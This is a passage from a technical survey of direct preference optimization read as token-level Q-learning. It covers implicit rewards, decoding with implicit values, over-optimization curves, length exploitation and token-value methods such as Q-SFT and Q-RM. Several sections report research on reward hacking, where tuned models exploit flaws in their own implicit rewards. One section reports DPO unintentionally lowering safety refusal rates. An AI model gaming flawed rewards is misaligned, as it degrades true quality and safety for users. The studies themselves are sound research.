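| aa | 2 | 0.535 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 2 |
| ab | 0 | 0.072 | 0.194 | −1.434 | 0 |
| ba | 1 | 0.197 | −0.240 | 0 | 1 |
| bb | 1 | 0.197 | −0.240 | 0 | 1 |

Each row returns the true reward. The first token "a" gets a positive implicit reward, even though the reference policy's answers average a reward of 1 whether they start with "a" or "b". A prefix scorer trained on average rewards, as in Controlled Decoding, would rate the two openings equally. The KL-regularized value is higher after "a" because it also reflects the optimal policy's ability to avoid "ab".

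The implicit rewards don't depend on when the true reward arrives. If a judge gave 1 point for either opening token and the rest of the reward after the second token, the totals, the policy and every log-ratio in the table would stay the same. We can therefore recover advantages from a DPO model, but not the timing of the reward.

### How much the token view adds

The token probabilities can be calculated from the four answer probabilities in the table. The chance of starting with a is 0.535 + 0.072 = 0.607, and dividing 0.535 by 0.607 gives the 0.881. If there are enough comparisons to determine the probability of every answer, the token-level derivation adds structure but no information. The loss is also identical, so reading DPO as Q-learning doesn't change the model that training produces.

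Real data cover a tiny share of the possible answers, and then the split of credit over tokens becomes a guess. Suppose the data compare only "aa" with "ba", often enough to show that people prefer "aa" 73% of the time. The loss then asks for a margin of 1 between the two implicit rewards, and very different policies provide it:

| Policy | P(a first) | P(a after a) | P(a after b) | Margin of "aa" over "ba" | Probability of writing "ab" |
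|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.607 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |
| All credit to the first token | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| All credit to the second token | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.331 | 1 | 0.05 |

The second policy fits the data perfectly but writes the worst answer more often than the reference policy, which does so 25% of the time. Adding comparisons of "aa" with "ab" and of "ba" with "bb" would fix this, because three comparisons linking the four answers determine all their probabilities. With 200-token answers and a vocabulary of 20,000, there are too many possible answers to link this way.

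Rashid and colleagues proved that ordinary reward models have the same freedom. DPO narrows it somewhat. In each state the model's probabilities must sum to one, so a token's implicit reward can never exceed β log(1/π_ref(a|s)). At β = 0.1, a token that the reference policy writes half the time can receive at most 0.07, while a one-in-a-million token can receive up to 1.4. Only the rarest tokens, which have the least data behind them, can therefore receive the largest positive implicit rewards. A neural network also shares its weights across prompts, so what it learned from thousands of other answers may help it split the credit sensibly in a given one. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues likewise say that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

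### When someone else writes part of the text

The derivation assumes that the model's own token fully determines the next state, which isn't true when another person replies. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what happens to the cancellation. Let s_h be the conversation before the model's h-th message. The value of that message is now an average over the possible replies, and the total reward becomes

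R = V(s_1) + Σ_h β log(π_opt/π_ref) + Σ_h [V(s_{h+1}) − average of V(s_{h+1}) over replies]

V(s_1) still cancels between two conversations that start from the same prompt, but the last sum does not. That sum measures luck, or how much better or worse each reply turned out than the model could have expected. Ordinary DPO leaves this term out and attributes its effect to the model's own tokens.

The luck doesn't always average out over many pairs. Suppose a model can open a chat with a joke or a plain greeting, and the reference policy uses each half the time. The joke leads to a total reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. The greeting always leads to 0.9. With β = 1, the optimal policy slightly favours the joke, choosing it 52% of the time. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the joke wins only 36% of direct comparisons, because it usually earns nothing. DPO fits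 this win rate, so it learns to joke 36% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues bound the size of the neglected term. With probability at least 0.9, it is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the values after each reply, so the bound shrinks as replies become more predictable. The term vanishes in their application, where a language model solves mathematics problems by writing code and reading an interpreter's output, because the same code gives the same output. They trained on these exchanges with a multi-turn DPO loss that counts only the tokens the model wrote. The full procedure, which also collected new data during training, raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set.

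For conversations with people, they suggest training a value network with the Bellman equations, then using it to estimate the luck in each comparison and correct for it, but they leave this for future work. The correction would bring back the separate critic that DPO was designed to avoid, along with the critic's errors.

Other attempts to extend DPO to sequences of decisions needed the same assumption or replaced it with another. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) rewrites the loss in terms of how often a policy visits each state and action, and needs predictable transitions for the unknown terms to cancel. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) penalizes divergence between those visit frequencies instead of between policies. Its normalizer is then the same in every state, so it no longer telescopes. It appears once per step, so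 it doesn't cancel between conversations of different lengths. The paper avoids this problem with a loss that weights early steps more heavily than late ones.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues list multi-turn conversation and web-browsing agents among the promising uses of their result, but their proof applies to these only to the extent that the user or website responds predictably.

### Three altered summaries

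The evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens in practice comes from a small demonstration. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had given an interviewer a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars, was offered 38,000, and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary and introduced two errors, changing the offer to "250k" and the entry-level position to a "management position". They then coloured each token by its implicit reward.

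The two false statements had distinctly low rewards, and the other tokens kept roughly the values they had in the correct summary. The theory predicts this pattern. A false statement lowers the value of the text when the model writes it, and later words are scored relative to that lower value, so the second error shows up separately from the first. Two more altered summaries gave similar results, one with an invented "busted knee" in a post about shin splints and one with an "iPhone" in a post about video cameras.

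Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues present the three examples as qualitative observations, and three examples with no error rate can't show how often the method works. The altered words were also surprising in context, and a tiny change in a rare word's probability can change its log-ratio a lot. A fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 lowers the implicit reward as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Inserting accurate but unusual words into the same summaries would show whether the model penalizes falsehood or just unusual wording.

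### Beam search over implicit values

Value-guided decoders such as PPO-MCTS search for a continuation with a high total of reward and final state value. The token-level formula turns that search into something simpler. A decoder that looks K tokens ahead and also wants to stay plausible under the reference policy would maximize

Σ_t [r(s_t,a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t)] + V(s_K)

By the formula for single tokens, each bracket equals β log π_opt(a_t|s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}). The values telescope, V(s_K) cancels against the last term, and what remains is

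V(s_0) + β Σ_t log π_opt(a_t|s_t)

V(s_0) is the same for every continuation of the prompt, so the best continuation is the one with the highest probability under the optimal policy. The decoder can therefore find it without a separate value network. In the two-token example, "aa" scores 2 + log 0.25 = 0.61 on the first expression and 1.240 + log 0.535 = 0.61 on the second.

Beam search, a standard way to look for likely text, keeps a fixed number of partial answers (beams), extends each by one token, and retains the most likely results. If a DPO model were exactly optimal, beam search on it would be a search for reward. Since the model is trained on finite data, its estimates contain errors, and the search will find those too. Like the hard-maximum rule in Sequence Tutor, beam search also drops the part of the KL penalty that favours variety.

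Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this on 256 held-out Reddit posts with DPO models trained at three KL weights. GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the one people had preferred in the data. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary sampling, a gain they describe as comparable to those reported for Controlled Decoding. With more than five beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

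One of the sample posts described a shop worker who pricked her hand on a used syringe. With one beam, the model wrote that the syringe was probably contaminated with HIV, which was not in the post. With five beams, it produced an accurate summary that copied much of the post's wording. With 20 beams, it produced a similar summary, then started copying the post from the beginning and continued until it reached the length limit. Copying barely lowers a beam's score, because once it is under way each further word is almost certain. The summaries of the other two sample posts did not run on like this at 20 beams.

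The researchers interpret the decline as over-optimization, in which further optimization raises the estimated reward but lowers the true quality. They found a similar pattern in a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the same task. Two beams improved its win rate and shortened its summaries, while more than two made the summaries much longer and worse. That fits the theory, because PPO aims at the same optimal policy. However, the experiments don't include beam search on the reference model, so it's unclear how much of the gain or the decline comes from implicit values and how much from searching for likely text, which beam search does with any language model.

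Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest a safer use of the same scores, citing V-STaR, in which one model proposes several complete solutions to a problem and a DPO-trained model only ranks them. Like best-of-K, this limits the search to text the first model writes.

### Lending implicit values to another model

Because an implicit value is a ratio of two models' probabilities, developers can apply it to a third. *Proxy tuning* does this with a small model that exists in a tuned and an untuned version. For each token, the decoder computes

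π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) × (π_tuned(a|s)/π_untuned(a|s))^w

where π_base is a larger model and w is the guidance strength. If the small model's tuning was optimal at KL weight β, the ratio equals exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), with Q in the earlier notation that leaves π_ref out. Proxy tuning is then value-guided decoding of the same form as ILQL's, with a strength of w/β. When the base model is the untuned model itself and w = 1, the formula returns the tuned model exactly.

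In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), w is 1, so the method adds the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. The decoder needs no access to the large model's weights, but all the models must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines models at the byte level. It steered Llama 3.1 8B, a pre-trained model, with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B. The combination consistently outperformed both Llama alone and the tuned OLMo.

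Like Controlled Decoding's values, these values describe how one particular model finishes a text, so they may not suit the large model. If the small model's tuning was not KL-regularized, Lemma 1 still guarantees that the ratio encodes some reward, but that reward may not be sensible.

### Integrated Value Guidance

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit values with explicit values, which come from a trained prefix scorer, in the same two decoders. One decoder reweights single tokens, as in proxy tuning. The other is a beam search over chunks, which works like blockwise decoding but keeps several partial answers at a time. The paper's combined method, Integrated Value Guidance (IVG), uses implicit values for the tokens and explicit values for the chunks.

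The first experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to steer larger models of the same family. Implicit values worked better for choosing individual tokens, while explicit values worked better for choosing chunks of text. Token-level guidance by implicit values helped most when the goal was positive movie reviews, where replacing a word such as "dislike" with "like" can be enough to make the review positive.

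The harder test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. The guided models had already been tuned to follow instructions. The implicit values came from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model before and after DPO. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for answer length.

| Guided model | No guidance | Implicit values on tokens | Implicit values on chunks | Explicit values on chunks | IVG |
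|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.9 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 |

Implicit token values alone barely changed the win rate. None of the four changes reached 1 point, and a win rate of 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With a second pair of guide models, which Liu and colleagues trained from Llama 2 7B, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +1.5 points. Most of IVG's gain came from the explicit scorer. Averaged over both sets of guides, explicit chunk values alone added 5.1 points and IVG added 5.9, but IVG did worse than explicit chunk values alone in three of the eight cases.

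The table's comparison of implicit and explicit values is a little unfair, because the explicit scorer used a strong reward model built on the newer Llama 3. The second set of guides gives a more even comparison, since both kinds of value came from Llama 2 7B. Explicit values still scored 1 to 4 points higher on chunks for all four guided models.

These weak token-level results are compatible with the success of proxy tuning. In the byte-level experiment, the large model was untuned, so the small pair could supply basic instruction-following behavior, which the chat models on AlpacaEval already had. Implicit guidance was also slower, since it runs two extra models for every token while the chunk scorer runs once every 30 tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that chunk-level search alone may be more efficient in practice.

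Applying the explicit scorer to single tokens was the only combination that did serious damage. Liu and colleagues set its strength on Llama 2 7B Chat, where the answers' score under an independent reward model barely changed, from 1.24 to 1.26. At the same strength, the score fell from 2.05 to −8.01 for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 1.89 to −3.58 for Mixtral. Implicit values never failed in this way, probably because each is computed from two working language models, so guidance at moderate strength pulls the output towards text that a real model would write, whereas nothing similar constrains a trained scorer on tokens that its training data did not cover.

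## 2024 to 2026: How policies trained by direct preference optimization exploit their implicit values

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, and the policy generates no outputs to be scored during training. Even so, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking how over-optimization would appear in DPO and whether a slight drop in one of their performance curves was an example. Their early results suggested that DPO policies generalize to unfamiliar data about as well as PPO policies, though they called for a fuller study. Several groups tested DPO more thoroughly in 2024.

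### How a policy exploits values it carries itself

By the definition of the implicit reward r, a DPO model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). An error in r therefore changes the model's outputs directly, even if no decoder searches for such errors. If training leaves an answer's implicit reward 0.2 too high at β = 0.1, the model gives that answer about seven times (e²) as often as it should.

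The preference data constrain very few of these values, because the loss depends only on the difference in value between two recorded answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote for the second over the first. If the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes the loss, whether it writes each of them half the time or writes the third answer 99% of the time. The paper also proves a more general result, in which infinitely many policies reach the same minimum and some of them put a lot of probability on answers outside the data.

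To see where training ends up, the researchers built a small task with three successive choices of three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. A recurrent network first imitated three of the sequences and then learned from a single preference between two of them. The researchers tried DPO and two related losses: IPO, which pulls the margin between the two implicit rewards towards 1, and SLiC, which pushes the margin up to 1 and then stops. Under all three losses, the network moved substantial probability to a few sequences outside the preference data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy, differing results, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine a single solution. Training on a single pair is an extreme case, chosen to exaggerate the shortage of data.

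### Why preferred answers become less likely

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues explain the falling probability of preferred answers by averaging the implicit reward over text that the reference policy would write:

E_ref[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The sum in the middle is the negative KL divergence, so the average implicit reward starts at zero and any change to the policy makes it negative. This divergence is an average over the reference policy's text, while the penalty in the RLHF objective is an average over the tuned policy's text.

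Developers usually make the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers, so those answers are roughly what the reference policy would write. The identity therefore applies to them, and their average probability has to fall even if training is perfect. In the earlier two-token example, the optimal policy's implicit rewards for the four answers are 0.76, −1.24, −0.24 and −0.24. Their average is −0.24, which equals the reference policy's average reward (1) minus the prompt's value (1.24).

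The choice of reference policy affects the implicit rewards, as the identity predicts. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning step, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the preferred answers' implicit rewards stayed above zero. They plotted only the rewards for this comparison, so it doesn't establish that skipping the step produces a better model.

The identity doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. Suppose a reference policy answers the museum question with "No, it is closed" 90% of the time, "No, it is shut" 5% of the time and "Yes, it is open" 5% of the time. One tuned policy moves 40 percentage points from the first answer to the second, and another moves the same 40 points to the third. The average implicit reward is −0.42β in both cases, although only the latter policy gives the wrong answer more often. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues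 warn that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favor of extrapolated responses.

### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tracked the lost probability in a very small setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model used a single token to say whether it agreed. After ordinary fine-tuning, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

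| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
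| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the preferred token, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. Models that skipped the initial fine-tuning gave similar results, so the identity in the previous section can't be the whole cause.

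Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a network represents tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, has another vector for each token, and computes a token's logit as the inner product of the two. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This also raises the logits of any other tokens whose vectors point in that direction.

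Suppose that each vector is a single number measuring how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. The direction from "Never" to "No" is then 1 − 2 = −1, which also leads towards "Yes". One step of that size, with the token vectors held fixed, has this effect:

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
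| Never | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The log-ratio of "No" to "Never" has increased by 1, which lowers the DPO loss, but the model now outputs "Yes" 29% of the time. If each token had an independent logit, the same step would always raise the preferred token's probability.

For longer answers, the similarity between the network's internal vectors along the two answers also matters. Razin and colleagues measure it with a score called CHES, which adds up the vectors along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled preferences. Training on higher-scoring groups reduced the probability of the preferred answers more, and training on the lowest-scoring groups increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer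 into the other did not predict the drop in probability.

The most worrying result came from training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. The researchers sampled two answers per request from each model, labelled refusals as preferred, and used a reward model to break ties. Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so most pairs resembled the "No over Never" example. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B, with similar drops on held-out requests.

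Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. The filter worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell again beyond that. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many different models caused no shift. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, so the shift may often be harmless there.

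### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization in ordinary RLHF by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labeled the training data for a second, proxy reward model. They optimized against the proxy and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

DPO has no proxy score to compare with a gold one, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted quality against KL divergence from the reference policy. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven KL weights each. This gave 63 final models, plus four checkpoints from each run. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-preferred summaries in the data.

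Under every loss, the win rate rose with divergence, reached a peak and then fell. Among the runs with small KL weights, most did best after only a quarter of the data, and their win rates fell as the divergence kept growing. The researchers fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this formula.

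The 1B model diverged furthest and began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization. IPO kept divergence lower than the other losses did, and at 6.9B it showed little or no over-optimization, probably because it penalizes margins above 1, whereas DPO always rewards wider ones. SLiC stops rewarding wider margins at 1 but doesn't penalize them, and it behaved much like DPO.

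The effect of model size appears to conflict with a general theory in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group DPO with reinforcement learning as methods that push a model into the blind spots of a flawed evaluator, and argue that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. The theory and the result may be compatible, because a stronger policy can find more flaws in a fixed evaluator, but in DPO the policy is the evaluator, so both improve together. The Pythia experiments stop at 6.9 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the computing power to go further, so they don't settle how models well above that size behave.

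Ordinary training statistics barely predicted the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was almost unrelated to summary quality. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The DPO loss was no more informative. To stop at the peak, a developer therefore has to generate answers during training and have someone judge them.

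The curves also support DPO's defenders on falling likelihoods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted the win rate against how far the preferred answers' average implicit reward had fallen. As this reward fell, quality first improved and then declined. They conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement, which agrees with the identity. The experiments do not compare DPO with PPO, so the curves show a weakness that DPO shares with RLHF but not which method suffers more.

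In an appendix, the same researchers suggest that a DPO model, read as a Q-function, overestimates the value of unseen tokens as offline Q-learning does, especially when β is small. This is consistent with the worse results at small KL weights. However, any language model can be read as a Q-function in this way, and DPO training never computes a bootstrapped target. Gaps in the preference data are enough to explain the worse results.

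### Longer answers

Length is the clearest example of a feature DPO exaggerates. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 vs. 75.7 tokens for dialogue, 37.9 vs. 35.2 for summaries). The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller KL weights made the models' answers longer.

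To find the cause, Park and colleagues compared the implicit reward with answer length. The two had little or no correlation on recorded answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers the DPO models wrote. They interpret this as exploitation outside the training data, which a check on the recorded pairs alone would have missed.

Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic, though. When a model samples its own text, the average log-ratio at each token is KL(π ‖ π_ref) for that state, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow with length even if training taught no preference for long answers. The doubled length of the answers is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than the correlation.

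Their fix subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward. The optimal policy becomes proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − α|y|)/β), where |y| is the number of tokens. Deriving the DPO loss from this policy adds one term, α(|y_w| − |y_l|), inside the logistic function.

If the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer and α = 0.01, the extra term is 0.5. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.38. The model learns less from the pair because the extra term attributes part of the preference to length. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62.

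The penalty cut the length of the answers sharply without a statistically significant change in win rates as judged by GPT-4, which tends to favor longer answers. Among models whose answers had the same average length, those with the penalty and a small KL weight beat ordinary DPO models with a large KL weight by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. On dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, by which time its answers had almost doubled in length. The penalized model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

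The length penalty does not prevent over-optimization in general. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added it to their 2.8B summarization runs, the win rate still rose and then fell as divergence increased, and they thought the penalty might even make the decline worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and at larger KL weights, and suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to change relies on simple features first. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss treats the likelihood of longer answers, and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter with improved performance.

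### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with an ordinary reward model. They trained both kinds from the same language models on the same preferences, using three training sets, then counted how often each picked the preferred answer. Each model was tested on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other sets. The table averages the results over the three training sets, and chance is 50%.

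| Base model | Same data, implicit | Same data, explicit | Other data, implicit | Other data, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The explicit model beat the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on familiar data, practically a tie, and in more than 90% on other data, where its lead averaged about 3 points and reached 7. It also won when the researchers changed only the prompts or only the source of the answers. Most of the drop on unfamiliar data affects both methods, however, since the explicit models also lost about 10 points there. The implicit reward was occasionally better. For Gemma 2B trained on chatbot conversations, it led by about 1 point on two of the other datasets and by 3.8 points on RewardBench, a collection of reward-model tests.

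This weakness matters most when developers use the reward to label new answers. Lin and colleagues tested this with repeated rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. In each round, the current model writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on the new pairs. On AlpacaEval, the length-corrected win rate was 5.9% for the starting model and 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two rounds with the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%, and two rounds with the explicit reward raised it to 13.9%. The gap between the two rewards is 2.7 points on 805 prompts, which would be less than two standard errors if the scores were independent.

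Fresh data address the basic weakness of DPO because they contain the current model's own text, including any answers it has come to overrate. A person or model still has to judge that text well, and the two answers in each pair have to differ in a way that matters. Razin and colleagues sampled their refusal pairs from the models they were training, but refusal rates still collapsed because most of the pairs contained two refusals.

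## 2024 to 2026: Methods that train token Q-values explicitly

A person comparing two answers or a program checking a final result gives one label for hundreds of tokens. If a 200-token solution goes wrong at token 120, a method that treats the answer as a single action also lowers the probability of the 119 correct tokens before it. DPO's implicit values split the label among the tokens, but preference data don't determine most of that split. From late 2024, several groups returned to training token values directly.

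### Q-learning as weighted fine-tuning

ILQL predicts values with new output layers, so it makes no direct use of the next-token probabilities that the model learned in pre-training. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, store the values in those probabilities instead. They fine-tune one copy of the model on the recorded data in the ordinary way to get π_ref. A second copy, p, learns from the same data with a weighted loss. For each recorded token a, in a vocabulary of N tokens, the loss is

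−B log p(a|s) − Σ_{a'≠a} ((1 − B)/(N − 1)) log p(a'|s)

B = r(s,a) + γ max_a' p_target(a'|s')/π_ref(a'|s')

B is the usual bootstrapped Q-learning target, with the ratio p/π_ref in place of the Q-value. The method assumes that total rewards are at most 1, so B can serve as a weight. As in ILQL, the target is computed with a slowly updated copy of the model.

Minimizing this loss gives each recorded token a probability p close to its frequency times its value. In the first museum example, "closed", "shut" and "open" had frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so p would be about 0.63, 0.16 and 0.01. Dividing each p by the token's frequency recovers its value. The remaining probability of 0.20 is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which gives about 0.00001 to each of 20,000 tokens.

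Hong and colleagues present p as a conservative estimate and state a theorem that p lies between π_ref × Q and Q for every token whose value isn't negligible. But the training target uses p/π_ref. Their proof shows that this ratio is never below the true Q-value, and it can be far above it. If π_ref gives a token a probability of one in a million, the token's share of the leftover probability makes its ratio about 10, and the maximum in B would select it over the true best value of 0.9. The last step of their upper-bound proof takes the fixed point of an inequality containing this ratio without showing that the ratio stays below Q, so the guarantee seems to have a gap. Clipping the ratio at 1 would prevent most of the overestimation.

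The decoder is much better protected against training errors. It multiplies π_ref(a|s) by exp(w p(a|s)), where w is the guidance strength. Since p is a probability, no token can gain more than a factor of e^w over another. Hong and colleagues used w = 1 for dialogue and web tasks, which caps that factor at about 2.7. They used w = 8 for chess, where a one-in-a-million token could reach a probability of at most about 0.3%. The drawback is that p mixes value with frequency. In the museum logs full of wrong answers, where "closed" is the best word but appears only 10% of the time, p would be 0.09 for "closed" and 0.16 for "shut", so the decoder would favour the second-best word.

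For the language tasks, Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, which deducts 1 point for each question or wrong guess, Q-SFT scored −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and plain fine-tuning −17.3. On Wordle, Q-SFT (−2.11) and ILQL (−2.08) scored about the same, but both networks started from random weights, so Q-SFT had no pre-training to preserve. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, they used the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6. Q-SFT completed 19% of cleaning tasks and 18% of cooling tasks, compared with 0% and 2% for ILQL. When they cut the Twenty Questions data to a tenth and tried larger versions of GPT-2, Q-SFT's lead over ILQL grew, which supports their argument about pre-training. However, they reported only final task scores and did not compare p or the ratio with the returns that followed, so the experiments can't show whether the overestimate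 described above occurred.

### A token reward model separate from the generator

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, object to reading token rewards off a DPO model. In one GSM8K example, the DPO log-ratios were large on line breaks in both the right and the wrong answer, and small on the dollar amounts that decided the result. They attribute this to noise from the reference model and to using one network to represent both how likely a token is and how good it is, since a token can be likely without being good.

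Their Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM) is a separate network that gives each token a score Z(s,a). The derivation follows the token-level reading of DPO, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, so that β log φ(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where φ is the softmax of Z over the vocabulary. Their network scores one token at a time, so computing that softmax would mean running through the whole vocabulary at every position. Chen and colleagues show that the effect of the normalizing sum is no larger than the entropy of φ, assume that this entropy is close to zero, and drop the sum. The loss for a preference pair becomes

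−log σ(β(mean Z over preferred answer − mean Z over rejected answer) − c)

with c fixed at a value such as 2.

The assumption is that the optimal policy is nearly deterministic. A choice between two equally good tokens already has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the assumption suits arithmetic better than ordinary prose. However, Chen and colleagues report negligible entropy in practice when training starts from a fine-tuned model.

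Dropping the sum also gives the loss the form of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that scores an answer by averaging its token scores. This loss does not determine how the score is split among tokens, as Rashid and colleagues proved for reward models in general. The Bellman equation is used to derive Q-RM but does not constrain its training, so sensible token scores have to come from the network generalizing across many answers.

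The PPO version standardizes the token scores Z over each batch and uses Z − β KL − V(s) as the advantage. The critic V(s) learns to predict the standardized score at each position, so it needs no bootstrapping. A simpler variant, based on REINFORCE, has no critic and weights each token's log-probability by its standardized score.

With Llama 3 70B Instruct as the reward model and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the policy, the best results were 93.48% on GSM8K and 64.19% on MATH, counting a problem as solved if any of 16 samples was correct. On single samples, Q-RM beat a reward model that scores whole answers by an average of 5.85 points with PPO and 4.70 with REINFORCE. It beat a token-level reward model by 4.56 and 5.73 points, respectively. Training on GSM8K converged 12 times faster with Q-RM than with the whole-answer model.

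Chen and colleagues also found that the whole-answer model could be more accurate at picking the better response and still train a worse policy. That fits with the token scores carrying extra information, but accuracy on complete responses doesn't test those scores. The direct evidence for them is a set of coloured examples in which Q-RM scores a correct "0.05" high and an incorrect "$135" low. Comparing the scores with estimates from sampled continuations would be a stronger check.

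*TGDPO* uses a DPO model's implicit rewards, which Chen and colleagues distrust, as token-level guidance. This lets some tokens deviate further from the reference policy than others. Its win rates exceeded DPO's by up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and by up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. If the first DPO model divides credit badly among tokens, the model trained with TGDPO learns from those errors.

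### Values from groups of sampled answers

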